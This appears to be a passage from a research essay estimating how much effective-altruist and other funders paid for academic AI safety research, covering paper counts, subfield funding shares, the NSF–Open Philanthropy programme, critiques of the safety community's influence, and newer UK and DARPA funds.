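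Even at those conferences, few safety papers deal directly with catastrophe. Interpretability, attacks that test a model's safeguards, and training methods for alignment made up 72% of the safety papers Silva and Oduro counted. Only 28 papers in six years, or 1.3% of the safety papers and 0.04% of all the papers, were mainly about controlling untrusted models, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Many interpretability researchers have catastrophic risks in mind, but their methods are also useful to anyone who wants a more reliable product.

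### Did grants or language models cause the growth?

The timing fits both explanations. In Silva and Oduro's data, safety rose from 1.5% of papers in 2023 to 4.0% in 2024, the largest proportional jump they report between consecutive years. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. Open Philanthropy had made its deep-learning grants in April 2022, and a lab that hired students that autumn could easily have published the results in 2023 or 2024.

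*How much of ML research is about AI safety* searches the full text of about 2,300 safety papers for safety organisations and funders. Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers (5%), the Long-Term Future Fund in 10 and the Future of Life Institute in 8. Without the 120 papers, safety's share of all the ML papers from 2019 to 2026 would fall only from 4.2% to 4.0%.

A wider group of organisations, including funders, training programmes and companies such as Google DeepMind, had links to 5 of the 9 safety papers in 2019 and 150 of the 954 (16%) in 2026. Without those 150 papers, safety's share in 2026 would still be about 7%, more than 20 times its share in 2019.

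This method probably misses some of the funders' influence. Authors often leave funders out of their acknowledgements, and the post estimates that it missed about 10% of links to organisations. A researcher who builds on a funded paper also has no reason to thank its funder. If early grants produced the ideas and datasets that later authors used, the funders' share of acknowledgements would fall even as their influence spread. Measuring this effect would require tracing citations from funded papers to unfunded ones.

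Growth by country also suggests that grants weren't the main cause. ETO's *AI safety*, which covers 2019 to 2024, shows that the number of safety articles grew by 66% in the United States, 365% in China and 1,481% in India. If grants were the main cause, growth should have been fastest in the countries that received them, but effective-altruist grants rarely go to Chinese universities, and none of the university grants named earlier went to India. The comparison is rough because AI research as a whole may have grown faster in China and India, and ETO's definition includes a lot of work that safety funders wouldn't support.

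(It isn't safe to combine ETO's two updates into one trend. The US share of safety articles is 30% in the earlier one and 21% in the later one. The implied number of US articles also falls, from about 13,500 to 11,829, even though the later period covers a more recent year. ETO presumably changed its data or its method.)

Language models better explain most of the growth. According to *Brainrot*, papers related to generative AI rose from about 15% of the total at leading conferences in 2022 to about 50% in 2025. With so many researchers studying these models, it was natural for some to ask how the models work inside or how users get round their safeguards. The change in safety topics also fits this explanation. Adversarial robustness was the largest safety topic at the three machine-learning conferences until interpretability overtook it in 2023, and tests for deception and dangerous capabilities,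 almost absent before, also appeared.

Grants and language models may also have reinforced each other. Safety funders had already trained people and developed research questions by the time the models made those questions practical to study. If so, a small amount of early money could have influenced what newcomers studied, even if most would have worked on language models anyway.

### Has research on present harms lost out?

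Critics especially worry that money and attention for catastrophic risks crowd out research on harms such as discrimination. Silva and Oduro argue that safety has overshadowed AI ethics. In their count, safety papers outnumbered ethics papers for the first time in 2025, by 1,282 to 1,213.

But the number of ethics papers also grew, almost quadrupling from 318 in 2020, and their share of all papers stayed between about 5% and 7%. At the machine-learning and language conferences, where nearly all the safety papers appear, ethics papers made up 4.2% of the total in 2025. Their average share over the whole six-year period was 4.1%, calculated from Silva and Oduro's totals. So the share of ethics papers hasn't obviously declined, even where they compete most directly with safety papers for space.

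AI ethics research could still have grown more slowly than it otherwise would have. AI systems reached hundreds of millions of people in these years, so one could reasonably expect research on their social effects to grow as a share of AI research. Safety research is also a poor substitute for ethics research. Only 11% of the safety abstracts mention any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of the ethics abstracts, and just 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention race.

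If ethics did lose potential researchers, safety wasn't the only subject competing for them. Generative AI's share of conference papers rose by about 35 percentage points in three years, while safety's rose by about six points in five years. Since 2025, the federal government has also directly discouraged some ethics research. Its agencies have flagged words such as "equity" and "inclusion", which are common in research on algorithmic bias. A fall in ethics papers over the next few years would therefore be weak evidence that safety funders had drawn researchers away.

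#### Evidence about attention and funding

The best experiments on whether one AI risk distracts from another studied the public. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how people respond to warnings about AI catastrophe. Participants stayed more worried about present problems such as bias, misinformation and job losses than about catastrophe. A summary by Hoes, quoted in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, gives the number of participants as 10,800. In the University of Zurich's account, Hoes concludes only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present ones.

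The experiments are good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry to divide between AI risks, but they are much weaker evidence about research, where time and money are limited. A doctoral student has time for only one thesis, and a department that hires a safety researcher may not be able to hire anyone else that year. The experiments also measured what people thought, not how funders or hiring committees divided their budgets.

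Funding for organisations that work on present harms didn't collapse after concern about extinction surged in spring 2023. That August, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year, up from $114,000 a year under its 2021 grant. It also gave Timnit Gebru's institute $1.1 million over two years, or $550,000 a year, up from $333,000. In November, ten US foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects.

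These examples make an immediate loss of funding unlikely, but two grantees and a pledge are too few to rule out a slower one. The examples also mostly involve nonprofits, whereas a professor who studies bias depends more on federal agencies and companies. That professor might lose students to safety research without losing any foundation money.

The size of the grants puts a rough limit on how much research they could have displaced directly. Suppose the $20 million supports 182 students, each of whom would otherwise have published one ethics paper a year at the ten conferences. Ethics would then have had about 1,395 papers in 2025 instead of 1,213, so the grants would have reduced its output by 13%. This is a worst case, because most of these students would probably have studied something else in machine learning. If they had chosen ethics only as often as other authors did, about 6% of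 the time, ethics would have lost 11 papers, compared with the 20,160 papers on all topics that the conferences accepted.

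## Small subfields where safety grants were a large share

Effective-altruist grants may have paid for half or more of US academic research on AI alignment around 2023. They probably paid for between 7% and 18% of interpretability research, and 10% or less of research on adversarial robustness (how well a system withstands inputs designed to fool it). These estimates are much rougher than the ones for AI research as a whole, because universities don't report spending on any of the three subjects separately.

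One way to estimate total spending on safety research is to assume that universities spend money on a topic in proportion to the papers it produces. In Silva and Oduro's count, safety made up 1.5% of papers at leading conferences in 2023 and 4.0% in 2024. US universities spend an estimated $1.37 billion a year on AI research, so those shares would put their safety spending at $21 million and $55 million a year. The $55 million figure is probably better for 2023 spending, since papers tend to appear a year or so after the money is spent.

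Interpretability, attacks on models' safeguards and training methods for alignment together made up 72% of the safety papers. If they had equal shares, universities spent between $5 million and $13 million a year on each. The total for robustness should be larger, because Silva and Oduro leave out older work on systems such as image classifiers. The table below doubles it, which is a guess. The table uses the larger totals, but the range in its last column also covers the smaller ones.

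| Subfield, about 2023 | All US academic funding | Effective-altruist | Federal | Company | Effective-altruist share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | $13 million | $6.5 million | $4.4 million | $0.3 million | Half or more |
| Interpretability | $13 million | $0.9 million | $8.1 million | $0.6 million | 7–18% |
| Adversarial robustness | $26 million | $1 million (assumed) | $16.6 million | $1.2 million | 4–10% |

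The federal and company columns divide the rest of the money in the same proportions as funding for all university computing research. Universities' own funds and other sources make up the remainder. Federal agencies have shown little interest in alignment, so the table probably overstates their share of the alignment row. The company column includes only money that appears in universities' accounts.

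### Alignment

The $6.5 million a year for alignment includes $2.4 million for the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley and $0.5 million for Percy Liang's group at Stanford. The remaining $3.6 million is an estimate for part of the April 2022 deep-learning round. Open Philanthropy sorted the round's recipients by research direction, and 12 of the 19 at universities worked on either human feedback or truthful AI. The estimate covers those 12 and assumes that the awards were equal and spread over two years.

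If the smaller total of $5 million were right, the grants would exceed the cost of all alignment research at US universities, which is impossible. But the grants also pay for things that don't lead to papers at these conferences, such as student training, so the true share could be well above half. The share also depends heavily on CHAI, which received more than a third of the money.

The timing supports the critics' case more here than in the other two subfields. Open Philanthropy helped launch CHAI in 2016, when hardly anyone published on alignment at the main conferences. It funded six university researchers to work on human feedback seven months before ChatGPT made that technique famous.

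But the grants built on earlier work. Gavin Leech's *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* lists academic work since 2004 on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goals from their behaviour. Companies also did much of the early work on training models with human feedback. Safety funders seem to have paid academics to take up an already promising idea, which a commercial product then made widely important.

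### Interpretability

One group of grants in the 2022 round seems to cover interpretability, and it includes four university researchers. Two work in Canada, so only David Bau at Northeastern and Ruth Fong at Princeton count towards the US share. Their grants, including a later one to Bau, total about $0.9 million a year. This figure surely misses some interpretability grants, but it would have to triple to reach even a fifth of the larger total.

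More of the safety money for interpretability may have gone to groups outside universities. In November 2023 Open Philanthropy gave $2.6 million to EleutherAI, a nonprofit, for interpretability research. That is slightly more than the four university researchers would have received in total if the 2022 awards were all the same size.

Interpretability was already a popular subject before the safety grants. DARPA started a programme on explainable AI in 2017, and in 2020 Leech described transparency, a closely related subject, as "a huge academic fad". Interpretability became the largest safety topic at the three main machine-learning conferences in 2023, a year after the grants, but two American labs can't account for much of its later growth.

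Safety grants could still have influenced which questions researchers asked. Much of the earlier interpretability work tried to explain a system's decision to the person affected by it, such as someone refused a loan. Safety funders are more interested in reverse-engineering a model to find out whether it has learned something dangerous. A small amount of money might shift the field from the first aim to the second without changing its size, so counting interpretability papers would not reveal the change.

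### Adversarial robustness

Many academics were already working on robustness before safety funders made major grants. In 2013 researchers showed that changes too small for a person to notice could make an image classifier give the wrong answer. Leech dates adversarial training, in which a system is trained on such inputs, to 2015. From about 2020, DARPA's GARD programme (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception) paid universities and companies to develop better defences. The military has reason to want them because an enemy could try to fool a system that identifies targets.

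Open Philanthropy has also funded robustness research at universities, for which the table includes an estimated $1 million a year. If the true figure were three times as high, it would still be 11% of the larger total. Robustness was already the most common safety topic at machine-learning conferences before the 2022 grants, which suggests that safety funding did not largely determine what academics worked on.

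### How much safety research would academics do anyway?

The estimates above assume that other funders pay for a lot of relevant research. Leech and Stephen McAleese, who wrote the funding overview discussed earlier, disagree about how much. Leech argued in 2020 that ordinary academic work contributes about as much to AI safety as effective altruism does. McAleese estimated that academia contributes between $220,000 and $64 million a year without effective-altruist funding, which is enough for between two and about 580 doctoral students at $110,000 each.

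Leech calculates the fraction of AI research that is relevant to controlling very advanced systems as follows:

*relevant fraction = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)*

Here C is the share of AI work that makes systems more capable, and CS is the part of it that also helps with the safety of current systems. S is the share of AI work aimed directly at the safety of current systems. SL is the part of that safety work that would carry over to far more advanced ones. Because SL appears in both terms, the formula simplifies:

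*relevant fraction = SL × (C × CS + S)*

The estimate is therefore proportional to SL, the share of work that carries over. Suppose that C is 90%, CS is 1% and S is 2%, ETO's rough figure for safety's share of AI research. The part in brackets is then 2.9%, or 2,610 people if 90,000 academics work on AI. If a tenth of their work carries over, the result is 261 people, or 52 after Leech's 80% discount. That is about half of Leech's figure of roughly 110 for the movement itself. If half carries over, the discounted figure is 261, more than twice the movement's.

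McAleese's range depends on nearly the same assumption. The low end counts only academics who belong to the movement, which amounts to setting SL at zero for everyone else. The high end includes the others. His best guess was about $1 million a year, so he evidently thought that little ordinary academic work was relevant, or that it should be heavily discounted. Both authors count work at centres like CHAI under effective altruism, not academia.

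The funders' share depends heavily on which estimate of funding from other sources is used. The low estimate of safety grants to universities in 2023 was $9 million. If other sources contributed $220,000, the grants were 98% of the total. Using McAleese's best guess for other sources, they were 90%, and using the top of the range, they were 12%.

Leech supports the higher view with nine examples of academic research that proved useful for alignment, including inverse reinforcement learning and adversarial training. But the examples cover about two decades, and Leech thought two pieces of effective-altruist work from 2019 alone were more significant. A commenter pointed out that this fits badly with the claim that the two groups contribute similar amounts. The commenter also thought that alignment needs focused attention, so people with other goals will rarely solve its central problems.

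Another commenter objected that almost any cause looks well funded if you count everything related to it. Universities employ many people who study animals, for example, but that doesn't mean animal welfare gets plenty of attention. This is a good objection to using the academic total as a measure of neglect. It matters less for the question here, because a government-funded robustness researcher still works on robustness, and safety funders can't claim to have created that job.

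Part of the dispute is over what "AI safety" means. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider a simple definition that covers any project meant to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, but argue that it conflicts with how people in the field often talk and think about their work. Under that definition, research on biased hiring software would count as safety research, and the effective-altruist share would be lower than any of the estimates above.

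McAleese's low figures from 2023 now look far too low. Silva and Oduro counted 1,282 safety papers for 2025. Safety funders, companies and other countries paid for some of them, but $1 million a year could not have paid for the rest. The effective-altruist side has also grown. Longterm Wiki's *Field Building and Community* cites McAleese's count of about 600 full-time technical staff in AI safety in 2025, including people outside universities.

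### The programme that Open Philanthropy shared with the government

Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million and the National Science Foundation (NSF) $15 million to a joint safety programme. This is the clearest case of effective-altruist and public money paying for the same academic research, so it is useful for testing whether one funder influenced how the other spent its money.

NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) invited proposals from US universities and nonprofit research organisations. NSF expected to make about nine awards in each of two years. Smaller projects could receive up to $800,000 over at most three years, and larger ones up to $1.5 million over at most four.

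The call's topics included robustness to rare events, monitoring for unexpected behaviour, and reverse-engineering the internal logic of models. Its list of undesirable behaviour included "competently achieving unintended objectives", which is close to how alignment researchers describe their main worry. Most of the rest of the call would have been familiar to engineers who work on aircraft or medical devices. Applicants had to define safety in plain English, state their assumptions about the system's surroundings, and test whether their method met the definition.

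NSF excluded projects that would improve safety only by making a system more accurate. It also excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, so most work on adversarial attacks would not have qualified.

NSF later announced $10.9 million for 11 projects, an average of about $990,000 each. According to NSF's summaries, eight concern robots, vehicles, power systems or other systems that learn to act in the world. Researchers at the University of Virginia, for example, proposed to test self-driving software with rare but realistic situations that could make it fail. A Wisconsin project is about detecting data unlike any a system was trained on.

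Only two projects clearly concern generative AI. A Harvard team planned to seek mathematical assurances that systems like ChatGPT would not stray from their intended behaviour, in the "near and long term". A team from UCLA and Illinois planned to check and enforce safety constraints on systems that generate sequences. Its concerns included bias and alignment with human values. None of the 11 summaries describes an attempt to reverse-engineer a model, although the call had invited such work.

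The remaining $9.1 million presumably went mostly to proposals from the second deadline, in January 2024. At least one of the programme's projects is still running. The grants-search site GrantEngine lists an award of up to $400,000, ending in July 2027, to test safety methods on small self-driving race cars. NSF has archived the call, and universities can no longer apply.

#### Did private money steer public money?

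In Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed says that the safety community's philanthropies had "spun up" NSF grant money, and she mentions pools of $20 million. A forum announcement, *$20 Million in NSF Grants for Safety Research*, says the call for proposals followed a year of negotiation. This suggests that NSF would not have launched the same programme at the same time without outside encouragement. If so, each dollar from Open Philanthropy led to three dollars of public funding.

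NSF, however, contributed most of the money and assessed proposals under its usual merit criteria, plus some additional ones. Employees of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could not take part in proposals, even as unpaid collaborators. This rule prevented an obvious conflict of interest, but it wouldn't have stopped the funders from influencing the content of the call for proposals.

The 11 projects also look a lot like research that NSF would have funded anyway. They involve 15 institutions, only three of which (Berkeley, Michigan and Princeton) had researchers in Open Philanthropy's 2022 round. At the other 12, the programme mostly paid for robotics and control engineering. If Open Philanthropy wanted to get NSF to fund research on AI catastrophe, the programme achieved rather little for the money.

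Private money probably influenced whether the programme existed and what NSF called it much more than it influenced the research. Checking whether the winners already had federal grants for similar work before 2023 would help test this. If nearly all of them did, Open Philanthropy mostly joined a public effort, but if many had changed direction to apply, the critics would have a stronger case.

Even if Open Philanthropy caused NSF to spend its whole $15 million contribution differently, the effect on AI in general was small. That contribution came to $7.5 million a year over two years, or about 2% of the AI budget of NSF's computing directorate.

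### Building a subfield and bending one

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), which Ahmed and four colleagues began at Princeton in 2022, is the most detailed academic study of how the safety community gained influence. It describes the group as an "epistemic community", one with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge, and examines its web forums and career advice, AI forecasts, safety research, and prize competitions.

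Ahmed and colleagues started with the FTX Future Fund and looked at who did safety work with its money. In a related project, they asked people who work on alignment what they do each day and how they would know if they were making progress. Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, presented the two projects separately, so the published study of the community's culture is not just a report of those interviews.

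The study's main claim is that community-building and research reinforce each other. A student who joins a campus group reads the community's books, gets career advice from its organisations, and may end up at an AI company or a university. Members at these institutions then bring the community's ideas to a wider audience. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of conduct for the field, describes the risk of a monoculture in which people rely too much on trust and reputation.

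Ahmed described another route to influence in Hendrix (2024), *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*. Some computer science professors used FTX money to buy themselves out of teaching for a semester to do research. Ahmed says they saw it as just another grant and didn't look into the ideology behind it. A semester of a professor's time costs much less than a new lab, and researchers can redirect that time.

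The study has important limits as evidence about funding:

- **It doesn't measure shares.** It shows how the community spreads its ideas, but not how much of any subfield the community paid for.
- **It leaves other communities out.** Ahmed and colleagues chose not to study AI ethics researchers in depth, so they can't show that those researchers lost money or students.
- **Contributors to the same special issue reviewed each other's papers.** One of its editors, Jacob Metcalf, defended this as supportive review for work on power that other venues had been reluctant to publish. But reviewers who share an author's outlook are less likely to spot weak arguments.

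The collapse of FTX also complicates a theory that emphasises money. In 2022 Ahmed asked colleagues why the research would matter if the community had dissolved a year later. The fund disappeared that November, but the community kept growing. This suggests that the community could survive losing a major funder. It doesn't show that funding was unimportant, because other donors remained and ChatGPT came out in the same month.

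A natural reply to the study is that creating a subfield is different from redirecting an existing one. If nobody else would pay for alignment research, a funder who supplies half of its money has added a subject to computer science without taking anything directly from existing ones. New subjects often start with one or two patrons. On this view, we should expect donors who look for neglected work to supply a high share of its funding, and this is no more sinister than a cancer charity paying for most of the research on a rare tumour.

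Transformer describes researchers worried about existential risk as having built their own intellectual ecosystem, largely outside academia. This supports the reply, because it means much of the growth didn't require university departments to give anything up.

Metcalf would disagree. He told Hendrix that the study shows "a very deliberate effort to change the course of science", with money that draws scientists into one ideology and obscures other paths. The new subfield still needs researchers, some of whom would otherwise have worked on something else. Once a subject has its own conferences, jobs and prizes, its assumptions can also spread to older subjects.

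The reply is strongest for alignment, where the subject was small and the funders' share was high. It is weaker for interpretability, which existed before safety funders arrived. Critics would need to show that grants changed which questions interpretability researchers studied, for example by drawing them away from explanations for people affected by AI decisions. With a share of 7–18%, that is possible but far from obvious. Safety funders did not create robustness research, and they paid for too little of it to have much control over it.

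### Newer public and company money

Governments have since begun to fund alignment research directly, and the UK government has done so together with companies. The UK's Alignment Project was worth £15 million (about $20 million) when it launched in 2025, and Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic also offered computing resources (Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*). By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, of which OpenAI supplied £5.6 million, or 21% (UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*).

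The UK AI Security Institute says the first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects. The average award was roughly £450,000, and the maximum was £1 million. The projects come from eight countries. Manifund also lists Schmidt Sciences among the backers. The share of the fund that came from effective-altruist donors isn't public.

The £27 million was worth about $36 million at the exchange rate at launch. Spread over two years, that would be $18 million a year, compared with about $14 million in effective-altruist grants for technical safety research at universities in 2025. This single pooled fund, with most of its money probably coming from governments and companies, may therefore have provided as much as the movement's grants.

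If half of the $18 million reaches university alignment researchers and none of that half is effective-altruist money, adding it to the alignment funding in the table lowers the effective-altruist share from 49% to 29%. This overstates the effect on the United States, because much of the money goes to other countries. Coefficient Giving's growth could also easily reverse this drop. If 2% of the $1 billion it expects to commit in 2026 went to university alignment research over two years, that would add $10 million a year and bring the share back to about half.

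In the United States, NSF launched AI Forge in June 2026 with a different partner, DARPA, and with help from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The programme covers interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness. DARPA (2026) takes these priorities from the White House's AI Action Plan and presents them as foundational research for national security. DARPA hopes early public funding will make it easier for AI companies to invest in the same subjects.

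Granted AI puts the awards at between $750,000 and more than $3 million per project, but no total budget is public. If AI Forge funded ten three-year projects at $1.5 million each, it would add $5 million a year. This is over five times the effective-altruist grants for interpretability in the table, though AI Forge would divide the money between three subjects. The program has not affected research yet. In August 2026, GovSignals' *About AI Forge* listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects.

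Granted AI notes that DARPA, NSF and other agencies had already funded parts of interpretability, robustness and AI control research. Control is the most interesting of the three because Redwood Research, one of Coefficient Giving's largest grantees, did much to develop it as a research subject. If AI Forge pays professors to study control in Redwood's sense, the federal government will be funding an idea that private safety money supported, with no private contribution to the programme. But DARPA and NSF may use the word more loosely. Their description also covers tools that provide evidence of reliable and auditable behaviour, which many engineers would want regardless of effective altruism.
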